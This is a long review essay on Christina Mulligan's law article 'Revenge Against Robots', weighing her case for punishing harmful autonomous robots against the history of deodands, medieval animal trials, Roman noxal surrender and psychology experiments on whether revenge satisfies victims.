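# Christina Mulligan's "Revenge Against Robots" and the history of punishing animals and objects

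## Mulligan's argument for revenge against robots

*Revenge against Robots* (2018) is an essay by Christina Mulligan, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, about what the law should do when an autonomous robot injures somebody. Most discussion of that problem is about whether the manufacturer, the programmer, the owner or an insurer should pay. Mulligan argues that payment may leave the victim unsatisfied, that some victims may need to see the robot itself punished, and that the law would have good reason to allow this. She draws her ideas for how to punish robots partly from old European law, under which authorities confiscated objects that had killed people, or gave a harmful animal or object to the victim's family.

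Mulligan studied philosophy before law. Her faculty profile, Brooklyn Law School's *Christina Mulligan*, describes her work as mainly on constitutional law and on property in the digital age. "Revenge Against Robots" is a seventeen-page essay published in 2018 in the South Carolina Law Review (volume 69, issue 3), between an article on lawyers' duty to understand technology and one on automated contract drafting. Mulligan herself calls the argument outlandish, but she returned to it in June 2025, when she spoke under the same title at a Dublin symposium on generative AI. The programme, Trinity College Dublin's *Symposium Objectives*, lists her on a panel called "Confronting the Abyss".

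### The driver who walks away

Mulligan starts from tort law, under which injured people sue for compensation. Lawyers usually describe its aim as making the victim whole, which in practice means paying enough money to put the victim back where they would have been without the injury. For example, a pedestrian hit by a car can sue the driver for medical bills, lost wages and pain.

In a different society, a government body or a charity might pay the pedestrian instead. It would pay at least as much, and quickly, and nobody would have to go to court. The driver would play no part, would not even face higher insurance premiums, and might never think about the pedestrian again. Mulligan expects a reader who imagines being that pedestrian to feel a nagging frustration, even with every bill paid.

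This is an appeal to intuition, and it seems a good one. But part of the sting surely comes from the driver being a person who could have cared and didn't. Mulligan has to show that the sting remains when a machine takes the driver's place.

Mulligan follows the philosopher Robert Nozick in distinguishing retribution from revenge, which people often confuse. Retribution is punishment a wrongdoer receives because they deserve it, whatever the victim wants, while revenge is harm done to a wrongdoer because the victim wants it. For Mulligan, revenge is only a means to *satisfaction*, which occurs when the victim, the wrongdoer or onlookers see the social standing and balance of power between victim and wrongdoer as restored.

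If the goal is satisfaction, hurting the wrongdoer is only one way to achieve it. An apology can also work, as can a court's declaration of who was in the right. Mulligan points to nominal damages, the token sums courts award when someone's rights were violated but they lost little or nothing. Her example is the singer Taylor Swift, who in 2017 won a symbolic dollar from a radio host in a groping case. Mulligan also cites research finding that plaintiffs who tell their own stories in court tend to feel better about the outcome, although they tend to receive less money.

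Her oddest example is the duel. A British commentator in 1817 put a duellist's chance of death or injury at one in four, and the seconds often declared honour satisfied after a single harmless exchange of fire. A duel didn't necessarily prove who was in the wrong. But each man had put his life in the other's hands, and Mulligan suggests that this changed how they regarded each other, as well as repairing their reputations.

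In all of these examples, the other party can apologise, lose a case or lower a pistol, but a robot can't do any of these in a way that means much to the victim. Mulligan sees this problem, and cites an experiment in which revenge satisfied people when the offender recognised what the revenge was for. Late in the essay, she proposes that an authority or the public supply the recognition that the robot can't.

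### Anger at the machine

When a self-driving car replaces the driver, Mulligan sees two questions where lawyers tend to see one: who should pay the pedestrian, and how the pedestrian can get satisfaction. In many accidents, the victim can still seek satisfaction from a human or a company. If a part breaks, the victim can be angry at the manufacturer. If a simple device fails because of an obvious error in its code, the victim can naturally blame the developer. If many copies of a machine make the same mistake, people will suspect negligent design even when nobody can find the flaw.

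But people also get angry at the object. As evidence, Mulligan cites a Kentucky man who shot down a drone over his house and a scene in the 1999 film *Office Space* in which office workers carry a maddening printer into a field and destroy it with a baseball bat. This evidence is weak because neither machine is autonomous in her sense and one story is fiction.

Mulligan expects the reaction to be stronger with autonomous robots. By the definition she uses, an autonomous robot makes limited decisions based on what it perceives and on its internal state, while an ordinary machine follows a fixed sequence of commands. Studies had found that people feel more empathy for robots that seem more lifelike, and Mulligan infers that people could feel vengeful towards them just as readily. The inference is reasonable, but at this point in the essay it rests only on an analogy with empathy.

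The empathy research also matters to Mulligan because Kate Darling, a robot ethics researcher at the MIT Media Lab, had already built a legal argument on it. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, Darling (2012) collected cases of people who treat machines as if they were alive. Owners of Sony's robot dog AIBO would put it out of the room before they undressed. A US colonel stopped a test of a six-legged mine-clearing robot, which lost a leg with each mine, because he could not stand to watch it drag itself along on its last leg. Darling's argument concerns the people around such machines, which she does not think suffer. She takes it from Kant, who held that a man who has his old dog shot breaches no duty to the dog but damages the kindliness he owes to other humans. Darling suggests that a law against cruelty to lifelike robots might likewise stop people, especially small children,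 from picking up habits that they would carry over to pets and to one another.

Mulligan accepts the premise that the law should treat robots in whatever way is good for humans, but she draws the opposite conclusion. She argues that if punishing a robot helps its victim recover, the law should punish the robot, regardless of what it deserves.

The two arguments appear to conflict, because if battering a robot coarsens people, it should coarsen victims too. Mulligan replies that torturing an innocent robot differs from taking revenge, through a formal and sanctioned process, on one that has done harm. Such revenge might restore the victim's confidence and sense of autonomy. She presents this benefit as a possibility, and the reversal depends on it being real.

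She also raises a problem for both sides. Because people know that robots feel nothing, cruelty to robots may not corrupt anyone much, and revenge on them may not heal anyone much. Some might even say that feelings about robots are a mistake that people should train themselves out of. Mulligan grants that these concerns are real and falls back on Darling's later position that the effect on humans should decide. But that later work, *Who's Johnny?* (Darling, 2015), complicates her argument by reporting an experiment in which giving a robot a name or a story could change how people perceived and treated it. If the wish for revenge depends on framing in the same way, a manufacturer could presumably weaken it by making the robot look and sound more like an appliance, and the law would have less desire for revenge to satisfy.

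Darling has become more guarded about the evidence. In *How We Treat Animals Will Inform Our Future With Robots*, the philosopher Evan Selinger (2021) asked her whether abuse of robots leads to abuse of people, and she said there were no empirical answers yet. She added that nineteenth-century campaigners had claimed, without any evidence, that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people, and that the claim caught on anyway.

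### The robot that breaks windows

So far, the victim might still be mistaken, lashing out at a thing when the real cause is a person. Mulligan next argues that anger at some robots is not a mistake.

Mulligan's example is a gardening robot that can learn new behaviour. After an unusual series of experiences, one customer's robot starts breaking the ground-floor windows of an apartment building instead of pruning bushes, though no other robot of its kind does this. The programmers cannot explain the change because the learning algorithm is a "black box", too complex for even its designers to understand. The example raises the question of what caused the broken windows.

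Lawyers distinguish two senses of cause. A but-for cause is any condition without which the harm would not have happened. Every event has thousands of these, and here they include the programmers' work. A proximate cause is one that courts consider close enough to the harm to justify legal responsibility. Mulligan argues that the makers are not the proximate cause. The other garden robots behave normally, so nobody could reasonably have foreseen the damage, and a chain of later events in this robot's history came between its manufacture and the damage. She concludes that the robot itself is the proximate cause and writes that any other answer "tortures the meaning of 'proximate cause.'" The law may still make the manufacturer pay, but a legislature cannot redirect the victim's feelings, and being angry at the robot is then as rational as being angry at a dog that has bitten the mailman.

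Showing that no human proximately caused the damage does not show that the robot did. Possibly nobody and nothing did, as with a falling branch. Mulligan addresses this by comparing robots to animals. She says that training and circumstances influence both animals and learning robots, but that people most reasonably see both as the causes of their own actions. Darling uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. She told Selinger that holding a runaway robot responsible is as absurd as holding a tiger responsible after a zookeeper has negligently let it out. They disagree less than it seems, because Darling's example includes a negligent zookeeper, while Mulligan designed her garden robot example so that nobody was negligent. Mulligan's conclusion depends heavily on that design. If the same fault turned up in a hundred garden robots, her own earlier remarks would imply that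 the victim should hold the company responsible.

### Free will and the rock

An agent can cause harm without being to blame for it. Many people think that blame requires free will, meaning that the wrongdoer could have done otherwise, and robots seem to lack it. Mulligan answers that nobody has settled what "could have done otherwise" means, or whether humans could have. A weaker notion of free will, which is easier to state, requires only that nothing outside the agent forced the action and that the agent did what it intended. Mulligan argues that autonomous robots meet this standard almost as well as people do.

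Mulligan also responds to the suggestion that blame requires understanding. She replies that a robot might be able to recall and describe what it did, and that humans often cannot explain their own actions satisfactorily. She adds that if understanding means conscious experience, the argument depends on another unsolved problem.

Mulligan then argues that the robot's moral status doesn't need to be settled. Either the robot is as blameworthy as a human, in which case punishing it is fair, or it is like a rock, which neither deserves nor fails to deserve any kind of treatment. In both cases, its moral status gives no reason not to punish it. If anything, the case for punishing a robot is stronger than the case for punishing a human, since the robot will feel no pain or shame.

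This dilemma is clever, but it leaves out beings that can suffer without being blameworthy, such as dogs and toddlers. Their ability to suffer is a very good reason not to hit them with a baseball bat. The dilemma therefore works only for robots that feel nothing. Mulligan assumes this of current and near-future machines, and in a note she excludes robots like Data, the self-aware android in *Star Trek*, which she takes to have rights.

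Mulligan is less careful when she asks whether doubts about free will change what the *victim* feels about the punishment. She says that the answer "ought to be" no, but an argument about metaphysics can't tell us what victims do feel. A victim who thinks of the robot as a rock may get about as much from punishing it as from punishing a rock.

### Forfeiture, payment, retraining, surrender

Peter Asaro, a media studies professor, had asked whether a robot can be punished at all, since it has a body to kick but kicking it may not reform or deter it. Mulligan answers that she aims to satisfy the victim, and she goes through several ways to do so.

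Under forfeiture, the owner loses the robot. Mulligan compares this to the law on dangerous dogs, which sometimes allows officials to put a dog down over its owner's objections. The California statute she cites is only a partial precedent. It allows animal control to destroy a vicious dog if releasing it would significantly threaten the public, so it supports taking the animal away, but because of future danger and not because of the bitten person's feelings.

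Forfeiture also invites an objection, because American governments take property used in crimes through civil asset forfeiture, often from owners who did nothing wrong. Mulligan's curriculum vitae lists a year as a staff attorney at the Institute for Justice (Mulligan, 2026), and her essay cites that group's material against the practice. She accepts the criticism but argues that robots are different because an autonomous robot is an agent, whereas a car is only a tool of the person who does harm with it.

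The reply explains why the robot is a fitting target but does little for the innocent owner, who loses the robot either way. Mulligan adds that the threat of forfeiture would encourage owners to train and control their robots carefully, and might create a market for insurance. Yet a few lines earlier she rejects the same defence of civil forfeiture because there is little evidence that owners' vigilance does enough good to outweigh the harm. She also concedes that robot owners can't know exactly which precautions will work.

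Perhaps for this reason she offers milder options. The owner could keep the robot and pay its value, as owners did under the later law of deodands (things that had caused a death and were forfeit to the English Crown). She thinks this might satisfy victims less, and she does not say who would get the money. If the robot is unique, or very expensive compared with the harm, somebody could instead be required to examine its code and look for a way to prevent a repeat, by adding to the program or by erasing some or all of the robot's memory so that it must relearn.

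Mulligan thinks noxal surrender might satisfy victims most. In this early medieval practice, the victim or the victim's family was given the animal or object that did the harm. The victim of a robot would get control of it, to use or destroy, and a public signal that the law had given it to them. She writes that they might then be quite justified in taking it to an empty field with a baseball bat. But her answer to Darling relied on formal process, which in surrender ends at the handover. What follows in the field looks a lot like the conduct that worried Darling.

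### How much history the essay contains

The essay's longest historical passage is about duels. Mulligan writes very little about the punishment of animals and objects, and nearly all of it is on the last two pages of argument. She gives deodands one sentence on page 594, with a note that quotes Anna Pervukhin's history of them, and discusses noxal surrender briefly on page 595, again drawing on Pervukhin. She mentions animal trials only in note 52, where she cites the older histories by E. P. Evans and Walter Woodburn Hyde and quotes the law professor Paul Schiff Berman on the difference between secular courts, which tried individual animals, usually for killing people, and church courts, which tried groups of animals as public nuisances.

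Mulligan's more important use of Berman's article on these trials comes much earlier, in note 12, where she cites it for the idea that a court process creates a shared account of what happened. She uses this general claim about courts to explain why a judgment can satisfy a plaintiff. She does not argue that because Europeans punished animals and objects for centuries, the practice must have satisfied them.

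Mulligan had also discussed the essay on Oral Argument, a podcast hosted by the law professors Christian Turner and Joe Miller. The episode page, Oral Argument's *Shutting Down Hal* (2017), announces a talk about "the salutary effects of smashing robots that have wronged you". It links to two topics that the essay leaves out, the trial of the rats of Autun, which was a French church case, and the Tree That Owns Itself, an oak in Georgia that according to legend holds title to its own land. Mulligan is more sober in the essay's conclusion, where she says that society will probably not return to "a literally medieval system of law".

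## What deodands, animal trials and noxal surrender were for

Mulligan's preferred remedy, giving the robot to its victim, has a precedent, but an unusual one. Under most of the old practices, an animal or object that had killed someone went to the Crown, a local lord or the hangman, and the victim's family had no right to it. How much the history supports her proposal therefore depends on why people did these things, which historians explain very differently.

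### A ladder and a railway train

On 18 August 1272, William le Cupere of Bedford climbed Cauldwell church to do some work. He saw two pigeons in the belfry, went in to look for them, fell through an opening and died the next day. The coroner, an official who investigated sudden deaths, put the case to a local jury. The jurors valued the ladder William had used at sixpence and declared it a deodand, a word that comes from the Latin for "to be given to God", as Hockstad (2023) explains in *Religious Reformation and the Law of Unnatural Death in England*.

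The ladder seems to have played no part in the fall. Edward Kirton-Darling's *Searching for pigeons in the belfry* uses the case to show how freely juries decided. The prior of Cauldwell had taken the ladder without permission and had to pay a fine, and Kirton-Darling suspects that the jurors somehow connected the prior with the death.

In a typical case, the jury decided whether an animal or a movable object had caused the death and then set its value. The sheriff or another local official was responsible to the Crown for that sum, unless the Crown had granted its right to a local lord or institution. Owners usually paid and kept the animal or object, according to Pervukhin's history of deodands. But when the stuntman Robert Cocking died in 1837 because his parachute failed, the Treasury received the parachute and gave it to a fund for his widow.

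Railways made deodands expensive. On Christmas Eve 1841, a train hit a landslide at Sonning, and its heavy goods wagons crushed the third-class carriages, which the company had placed close to the engine. Nine people died. The jury levied a deodand of £1,000 and attached "great blame" to the company. *The Times* reported that friends of the dead would get £100 each. Some of them petitioned the lord of the manor, who replied that he was not sure the money was his. The company's accounts show no payment to him.

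The judges of the Queen's Bench struck down several large awards in these years, including one of £800 in 1842. Thomas Wakley, a coroner and member of Parliament, told the Commons about a £2,000 award against a railway that had kept on an employee guilty of gross offences. He had checked the paperwork with the Attorney-General beforehand, but the court still struck down the award. In 1846 Parliament abolished deodands and, in Lord Campbell's Act, gave relatives the right to sue for damages over a death. Until then, a victim's death had ended any claim for negligence.

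Some families had received money from deodands before that. Kirton-Darling found two London widows who did so in 1825. One received £50 for a coach and horses that had run over a hairdresser, and the other received £10 for a cask of ginger that a labourer was carrying when he fell down a hole. In 1833 a jury apparently got a shipowner to support a widow by threatening him with a deodand. But these payments were favours or bargains, and relatives could not demand them.

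### A sow and some rats

In 1386 a sow in Falaise, in Normandy, tore the face and arms of a child, who died. The local court convicted the sow and ordered a professional hangman to maim its head and forelegs and then hang it, as Jen Girgen (2003) recounts in *The Historical and Contemporary Prosecution and Punishment of Animals*. Nobody knows why the sow was first dressed in human clothes. The viscount of Falaise paid ten sous and ten deniers for the execution, plus ten sous for a new glove. Evans (1906) included the hangman's receipt in *The Criminal Prosecution and Capital Punishment of Animals*.

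In secular cases, officers jailed the animal, sometimes alongside human prisoners, and the court weighed evidence before passing sentence. The owner lost the animal and occasionally faced a further penalty. In 1499 a court near Chartres condemned a pig for killing an infant and fined its owners eighteen francs for negligence, because the infant was their foster child.

When villagers complained of pests, a church court sent somebody to look at the damage and ordered prayers and processions. If these failed, the court summoned the animals and appointed a lawyer for them. The animals usually lost by default. Because the court could not jail a swarm of insects, it told them to leave, often within six days, on pain of a formal curse called an anathema.

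The most famous defendants were the rats of Autun, in Burgundy, whom villagers accused of eating their barley. Girgen dates the case to 1522, while Szerlip, in *Animal Trials*, gives 1510. The rats' lawyer, Bartholomew Chassenée, argued that a single summons could not reach rats living in many different villages, so officials read out a second one in every parish. When the rats still did not appear, he argued that the journey was long and that cats made it dangerous. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey (2011) writes in *Bugs and Beasts Before the Law* that the judge could not persuade the villagers to keep their cats indoors and let the matter drop. Girgen notes that such proceedings aimed more to prevent further damage than to punish.

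### Handing over the culprit

Noxal surrender is much older. The Twelve Tables, the Roman code of 451 BC, required the owner of an animal that had done damage to hand over the animal or pay. The jurist Gaius, in the fourth book of his *Institutes*, written in the second century AD, described the same choice when a slave or child did wrong. The victim sued whoever owned the culprit at the time of the lawsuit. If that owner chose surrender, the victim could do as he liked with the animal or slave.

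A case from 322 BC shows how literally people took the idea, although it concerned a broken truce with Rome and not a private injury. The Samnites decided to surrender the man responsible, Brutulus Papius, but he killed himself first, so they sent his body. Oliver Wendell Holmes Jr. (1881), in *Early Forms of Liability*, retells the story from Livy and points to a damaged passage in Gaius that seems to let an owner escape liability by giving up a dead offender.

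The early medieval practice described in the sentence Mulligan quotes also covered objects, but the evidence for it is thin. Mulligan took the sentence from Pervukhin, who cited Jacob Finkelstein, a scholar of ancient Near Eastern law. Finkelstein warned, in a passage quoted in smithblawg's *Deodand* (2013), that there is little direct evidence of Anglo-Saxon practice that we can trust to be free of biblical influence. The best-known example comes from King Alfred's late ninth-century code, which opens with a translation from Exodus. Under Alfred's law, a tree that had killed a man went to his relatives, who had thirty days to take it off the land.

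Exodus 21:28 required people to stone an ox that gored a man or woman to death, rather than surrender it. Nobody could eat its flesh, and the owner went free. But if the owner knew that the ox had a habit of goring and had not guarded it, he faced death as well, or a ransom.

| Practice | Who decided | What happened to the thing | Who received it | What the owner lost | What the victim or family got |
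|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deodand | Coroner's jury | Owner usually kept it and paid | Crown or local lord (usually the value) | Its value, or the thing | Nothing by right, sometimes a grant |
| Secular animal trial | Secular court | Hangman killed it | Nobody | The animal, sometimes a fine | A public execution |
| Church trial of pests | Church court | Order to leave, then a curse | Nobody | Usually no owner | Hope that the pests would go |
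| Roman noxal surrender | The owner, once sued | Owner gave it up or paid | Victim | The culprit or the damages | The culprit or money |
| Early medieval surrender | Custom, without a trial | Owner gave it up | Victim or family | The thing | The thing |
| Goring ox | Not stated in the verse | Stoned, and not eaten | Nobody | The ox and its meat | The ox's death |

Of the three practices, only noxal surrender regularly put the culprit in the victim's hands. Even in Rome the victim could not insist on it, because the owner could pay instead and keep the ox. Medieval courts that had live animals to give away did not necessarily give them to the victim's family. In 1457, a court at Savigny, in Burgundy, hanged a sow for killing a five-year-old boy. The owner refused to vouch for the future conduct of her six piglets. *Casting Justice Before Swine* (Gins 2023) reports that the court gave them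 to the lady of Savigny, in whose jurisdiction the trial took place.

### Vengeance on the thing itself

Holmes thought all of this began as revenge. His best evidence is whom Roman law made liable. The victim of an ox had a claim against its present owner, so the claim followed the ox from buyer to buyer. If liability had been based on carelessness, the victim could have sued whoever had charge of the ox when it did the damage. And the owner of a wild animal stopped being liable once it escaped, because he no longer owned it, even though wild animals are the most dangerous.

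Gaius explained surrender as a mercy to the owner, who should not lose more than the culprit was worth. Holmes disagreed, arguing that surrender came first and that payment was a privilege for an owner who wanted to buy off the vengeance.

The revenge account suits Mulligan best, and it is a good one, but the evidence doesn't quite prove it. Liability could follow an animal from owner to owner without anyone being angry at the animal, just as a mortgage follows a house from buyer to buyer. A victim who received an ox may have wanted it only for its value. Alfred's tree raises the same doubt. Holmes wrote of relatives receiving such trees, or of people chopping them up, to gratify "a real or simulated passion". But a tree is also useful timber, and the thirty-day limit for carting it away seems to fit a rule about timber better than one about passion.

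Walter Woodburn Hyde (1916), in *The Prosecution and Punishment of Animals and Lifeless Things*, agreed with Holmes about the early period. He wrote that among the Greeks, Romans, Germans, Celts and Slavs, the owner gave up a dangerous animal without a trial, plainly for retaliation. But he thought that by the time of the medieval trials, the Church's influence had turned reprisal into a regular system of punishment, much as had happened with human crimes. If he is right, the Falaise court was imposing retribution rather than revenge, and the wishes of the child's parents were irrelevant.

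Girgen sees more revenge in the later practice, and names revenge and the restoration of order as the two main reasons why people still punish animals. At Falaise, the sow's injuries copied the child's. Matching wounds look vengeful, but a court would also order them if it took "an eye for an eye" as a rule of justice. In a 1494 sentence that Humphrey quotes, a judge near Clermont condemned a pig so "that an example may be made and justice maintained".

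### An upset order, or an unexplained death

Finkelstein read the stoning of the ox differently. In Exodus, stoning was a penalty for offences against the whole community, such as worshipping foreign gods. On his reading, an ox that killed a person had committed something like treason, because God had placed humans above animals. He pointed to the verses that follow, where an ox kills another ox and the two owners sell the surviving ox and split the money, rather than it being stoned. The difference also has a more mundane explanation, which is that an ox that kills people is more dangerous to keep.

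Gins applies a similar idea to French pigs, arguing that their trials asserted human superiority over animals. Many earlier writers had supposed that medieval people tried pigs because they saw them as near-equals. In Gins's account, a pig that ate a child had upset the natural order, and the community restored it by showing that humans make the laws and can hang pigs under them. The record from Savigny names the judge, nine witnesses, the notary and the executioner, but none of the pigs. Gins doesn't claim that restoring order was the only motive, and lists retaliation, deterrence, removing a dangerous animal and compensation among the explanations that others have proposed.

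Evans thought that animals were punished partly out of fear of demons. People believed that an unpunished killing gave devils an opening to possess the place and its inhabitants, so the animal had to die to protect everyone. Hyde similarly explains the Athenian trials of objects that had killed people as a way to remove a pollution that would otherwise bring plague or drought. In Plato's version, the dead person's nearest relative appointed a neighbour as judge to clear himself and his family of guilt, and then cast the object out of the country.

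Humphrey argues that the trials served a psychological purpose. People lived with disasters they could not explain, and a court could make sense of an accident by turning it into a crime. Berman also looks for the trials' value in what they did for the community.

Humphrey says that revenge cannot have been the only motive, because people also put statues and bells on trial. But this assumes that nobody wants revenge on a statue, which is close to what Mulligan denies. In one of Hyde's stories, set on the island of Thasos, an enemy of the dead athlete Theagenes whipped his bronze statue every night, as if he were whipping the man, until the statue fell and killed him. The enemy's sons prosecuted the statue, and the Thasians threw it into the sea. The story is probably a legend, but the Greeks who told it evidently found such anger at a statue easy to imagine.

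### Juries, tithes and money

Pervukhin found that English juries bent the deodand to suit each case, whereas the explanations so far assume that the ritual meant what it appeared to mean. Lawyers, for instance, came to believe that a stationary object could not be a deodand if the victim was under fourteen. Pervukhin traces this belief to a legal writer, Staunford, who mistook a pattern in jury decisions for a law. When small children died, it was usually at home, and she thinks jurors did not want to take property from grieving parents. Kirton-Darling suggests that, if deodands often went to the bereaved, jurors may also have seen no point in taking one from parents only to give it back.

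Either way, these jurors were thinking about the people involved and hardly at all about the object's guilt. Money may also explain why deodands were an English practice. *The Ox That Gored, Jacob J. Finkelstein*, a summary of Finkelstein's book by the medievalist medievalkarl, reports Finkelstein's view that only England had a central state strong enough to profit from them.

The most thorough argument that money was the motive concerns the vermin trials. The economist Peter Leeson argues in *Vermin Trials* (2013) that the Church used them to protect its income from tithes, the share of about a tenth that it took from farmers' produce. Farmers cheated in ways that officials could hardly detect, such as hiding part of the harvest, so the Church relied on the threat of divine punishment. Insects tend to move on or die eventually, and if they did so soon after a bishop's court had cursed them,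 farmers had more reason to fear the same curse. The court had to time the trial carefully, because a quick one made success more impressive but gave the insects less time to leave.

Leeson says his theory explains why the trials clustered in eastern France and the neighbouring parts of Switzerland and Italy, and why they came so late, between the fifteenth and seventeenth centuries. The theory is ingenious and may be right about the bishops, but the farmers who brought the cases presumably just wanted the insects gone. Their handbooks recommended using a cat's bathwater to keep mice away, and turning to the Church if other remedies failed. Leeson's theory does not cover the hanged pigs.

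Holmes argued that a custom often outlives the belief that started it, and that later generations then invent a new reason for it. This may reconcile some of these accounts. Relatives in one century may have wanted revenge on a tree that had killed someone, and a jury in another may have fined a railway for bad management under a rule descended from the earlier one. That descent is uncertain, though, as Kirton-Darling cites one historian who thinks deodands may have begun as compensation for families and another who thinks nobody can say how they began.

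### How far to trust the stories

Nearly everybody who writes in English about animal trials depends on Evans. Girgen says that her article is unusually indebted to him, Hyde admits much the same, and Leeson remarks that many later authors essentially repeat him. Evans relied on nineteenth-century French jurists. Amalia Kessler, in *French and American Histories of Animal Prosecutions*, shows that the first of them, Jacques Berriat-Saint-Prix, began in 1819 by asking whether the trials had happened. He dismissed several reports as second-hand anecdotes and decided that others were sound. But these jurists also told a story of French law rising out of medieval superstition, and absurd trials made that story more compelling.

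Writers have continued to embellish the stories since. In the 1587 case against the weevils of Saint-Julien, a wine-growing village in the Alps, the villagers offered the insects their own piece of land, but the insects' lawyer rejected it as barren. According to Girgen, nobody knows how the case ended, because rodents or insects have destroyed the last page of the record. Yet Hyde says the court overruled the lawyer, and Humphrey says the weevils received a vineyard. Humphrey also says the Savigny piglets were acquitted because of their youth, while Evans lists a sentence confiscating them for complicity.

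In *The pig that was not convicted of homicide*, Colin Frank (2021) concluded that the sources do not support the story of a pig tried and burned near Paris in 1266 or 1268, which historians had long taken to be the first animal trial in France. He also concluded that historians need to check other standard examples against their sources. Gins uses the word "trial" cautiously because most of the surviving records are administrative papers, mainly receipts, and a receipt for hanging a pig does not show that a court heard witnesses first.

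The practice was real. Full records of some cases survive, including Savigny's, and Gins notes that historians are still finding new ones in the archives. The doubts are mostly about how often anything like a real trial took place, and about the colourful details. There is less evidence of what the victims felt, since a hangman's receipt contains nothing about the parents.

### What Mulligan can take from this

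If Holmes is right, surrender once gave victims the kind of revenge that Mulligan wants for the victims of robots. She would still have to decide whether a robot's owner may pay instead of surrendering it, as a Roman owner could, because that option takes the choice of revenge away from the victim.

Humphrey and Berman support a weaker version of Mulligan's idea, in which a public hearing satisfies people by settling what happened and who was to blame. But if people needed an explanation rather than a punishment, the court might have satisfied them without hanging the animal, and a robot's victim might need only a good accident report.

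Gins and Finkelstein's shared reading has something in common with Mulligan's. She wants to restore the victim's standing, and on their reading a pig trial restored the standing of humans over pigs. But everyone in the village had that standing, and the dead child's parents had no special claim to it, which may be why the court at Savigny saw no need to give them the piglets.

Church trials give Mulligan little support, because their aim was to get rid of pests and perhaps to frighten people into paying tithes. Deodands are an awkward precedent too, because the money normally went to the Crown, and the Sonning jurors blamed the railway company rather than the locomotive. They objected to where the company had put its passengers, and the deodand was their means of making it pay.

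## Whether revenge satisfies victims, and whether people want it against machines

The old records contain almost nothing about how a victim's family felt after the animal was killed or the object's value was paid to the Crown. Psychologists have studied how people feel after revenge more directly, usually by convincing students that a fellow student has treated them unfairly and then letting them retaliate. Mulligan cites two sets of these experiments. In one, revenge left people feeling worse. In the other, it could satisfy them, but mainly when the offender showed that they understood why the victim had retaliated, which is hard for a robot to do.

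### Paying to punish a cheat

Carlsmith, Wilson and Gilbert, in *The Paradoxical Consequences of Revenge* (2008), had students play an investment game in groups of four. Money put into a common pot grew by 40 percent, and all four players split it equally, so a player who put in nothing still got a quarter. One player messaged the others urging them to cooperate, then stopped contributing. She finished with $5.59, while the others averaged $2.51. Some of them could then fine her, paying five cents for every fifteen she lost.

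Fourteen of the 15 players who could fine the cheat did so. On a seven-point scale, this group's average mood was 3.52, compared with 4.79 for players who had no chance to punish her. Ten minutes after the game, the punishers were also thinking about her more than the other players were. Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that punishing the cheat kept her on their minds and prolonged their bad mood, while the other players had to move on. The statistical evidence for this explanation was marginal. Every punisher said they would have felt even worse without the chance to punish, so they seem not to have noticed any harm from punishing.

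People do seem to enjoy looking forward to revenge. *The Complicated Psychology of Revenge* (APS Observer, 2011), which Mulligan also cites, describes a Swiss experiment in which people deciding whether to punish a greedy partner showed activity in a brain area that processes rewards. But the researchers recorded this activity in the minute before the punishment, not afterwards.

These punishers acted for themselves, whereas a court that destroyed a robot would act for the victim. Carlsmith and colleagues examined this difference in a later experiment with 75 students, some of whom learned that another player had fined the cheat. These witnesses reported a better mood (4.33) than students who could fine her themselves (3.74), but their mood was not significantly different from that of students who heard nothing about fines (4.58). But when 98 other students imagined the game, they predicted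 that a fine would lift their mood from 2.36 to well over 4, whoever imposed it.

If these results carried over to robots, having officials destroy the robot would neither help nor harm the victim. Noxal surrender, which leaves the victim to destroy it, would be the worst option, although Mulligan prefers it. But the results come from groups of about 15 students who had lost a few dollars, which is weak evidence for these conclusions.

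The players who felt best did not know that anybody could punish the cheat. A victim who knows that the law allows revenge on robots but does not get it is in a different position. At the end, the experimenters asked the witnesses and the players who had heard nothing about fines to imagine that they had fined the cheat themselves. Both groups thought they would have felt better. Guilt may also have contributed to the punishers' bad mood, since Carlsmith and colleagues suggest that people dislike seeing themselves as someone who harms others. A person who smashes a robot might not feel that guilt but could still brood about the robot.

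Mulligan uses "satisfaction" to refer to restored standing, which isn't quite the same as mood, because a person can regain their standing and still be in a bad mood.

### What the offender writes back

Mulligan's case depends more on experiments by the psychologist Mario Gollwitzer and two colleagues, who compared two ideas about why revenge might satisfy victims. One is that seeing the offender suffer is enough. The other, which they call the understanding hypothesis, is that the offender must also understand what the suffering is for.

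*What makes revenge sweet?* (Jarrett, 2011) reports mixed results from the first experiment. Eighty-three students received an unfairly harsh mark on an essay, supposedly from a partner in another room, and the mark affected their pay. Students whose partner then lost money in a lottery were just as satisfied as students who had the chance to cut the partner's pay themselves, which suggests that the partner's suffering is enough. But among the students who took revenge, those who got a message suggesting that the partner realized they had done wrong tended to be more satisfied than those who got no message.

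In the second experiment nobody could take revenge, and a lottery decided whether the unfair partner lost or gained course credit. Students were more satisfied when the partner lost credit than when the partner gained it, but only if the partner also wrote to say that the outcome was what the partner deserved.

In the third study, students solved anagrams with a partner to earn raffle tickets for a €25 gift certificate, and the partner then claimed almost all of the tickets. APS Observer reports that about 60 percent of the students took full advantage of a chance to cut the partner's share. The partner then replied, either accepting that the student was responding to selfishness or complaining about the cut. Students who took revenge were more satisfied than those who didn't, but only when the partner's reply showed understanding.

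The students chose whether to take revenge, so that last comparison may partly reflect a difference between vengeful and forgiving people. The effect of the reply is more trustworthy because the researchers controlled what each student received.

The results give Mulligan's argument mixed support. The lottery in the second experiment suggests that victims can be satisfied without doing the punishing themselves, so a court could do it for them. The first experiment is more of a problem for her, because the avengers who heard nothing back tended to be less satisfied, and a smashed robot can't reply.

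None of these students was punishing a real person. The cheat in the investment game was a computer program, and Gollwitzer's team made up the unfair partners and wrote their replies. The students' reactions depended on believing that a real person understood. A chatbot could easily write the same contrite message, but a victim who knew a chatbot had written it might get no satisfaction from it.

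People also care about the offender's understanding when they choose a punishment. Molnar, Chaudhry and Loewenstein (2020), in *It's Not about the Money. It's about Sending a Message!*, recruited 1,959 people online and paired them up to do 50 tedious tasks for equal pay. One person in each pair divided the work, but could only choose splits that left the other with 40 or 45 tasks. The other person did not know the choice was restricted, and so thought the divider had been greedy. That person then learned that both would get a surprise bonus of a dollar, and that they could leave the divider's bonus alone or cut it by 50 or 90 cents.

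Only 20 percent chose to take 50 cents when the divider would never find out about the cut. When the 50-cent cut came with a note explaining that it was for being unfair, 41 percent chose it, and most of the increase came from people who would otherwise have taken 90 cents. A note that mentioned the cut without giving a reason made no significant difference. Some people gave up part of their revenge so that the offender would know the reason for it, and they might gain nothing by doing this if the offender were a robot.

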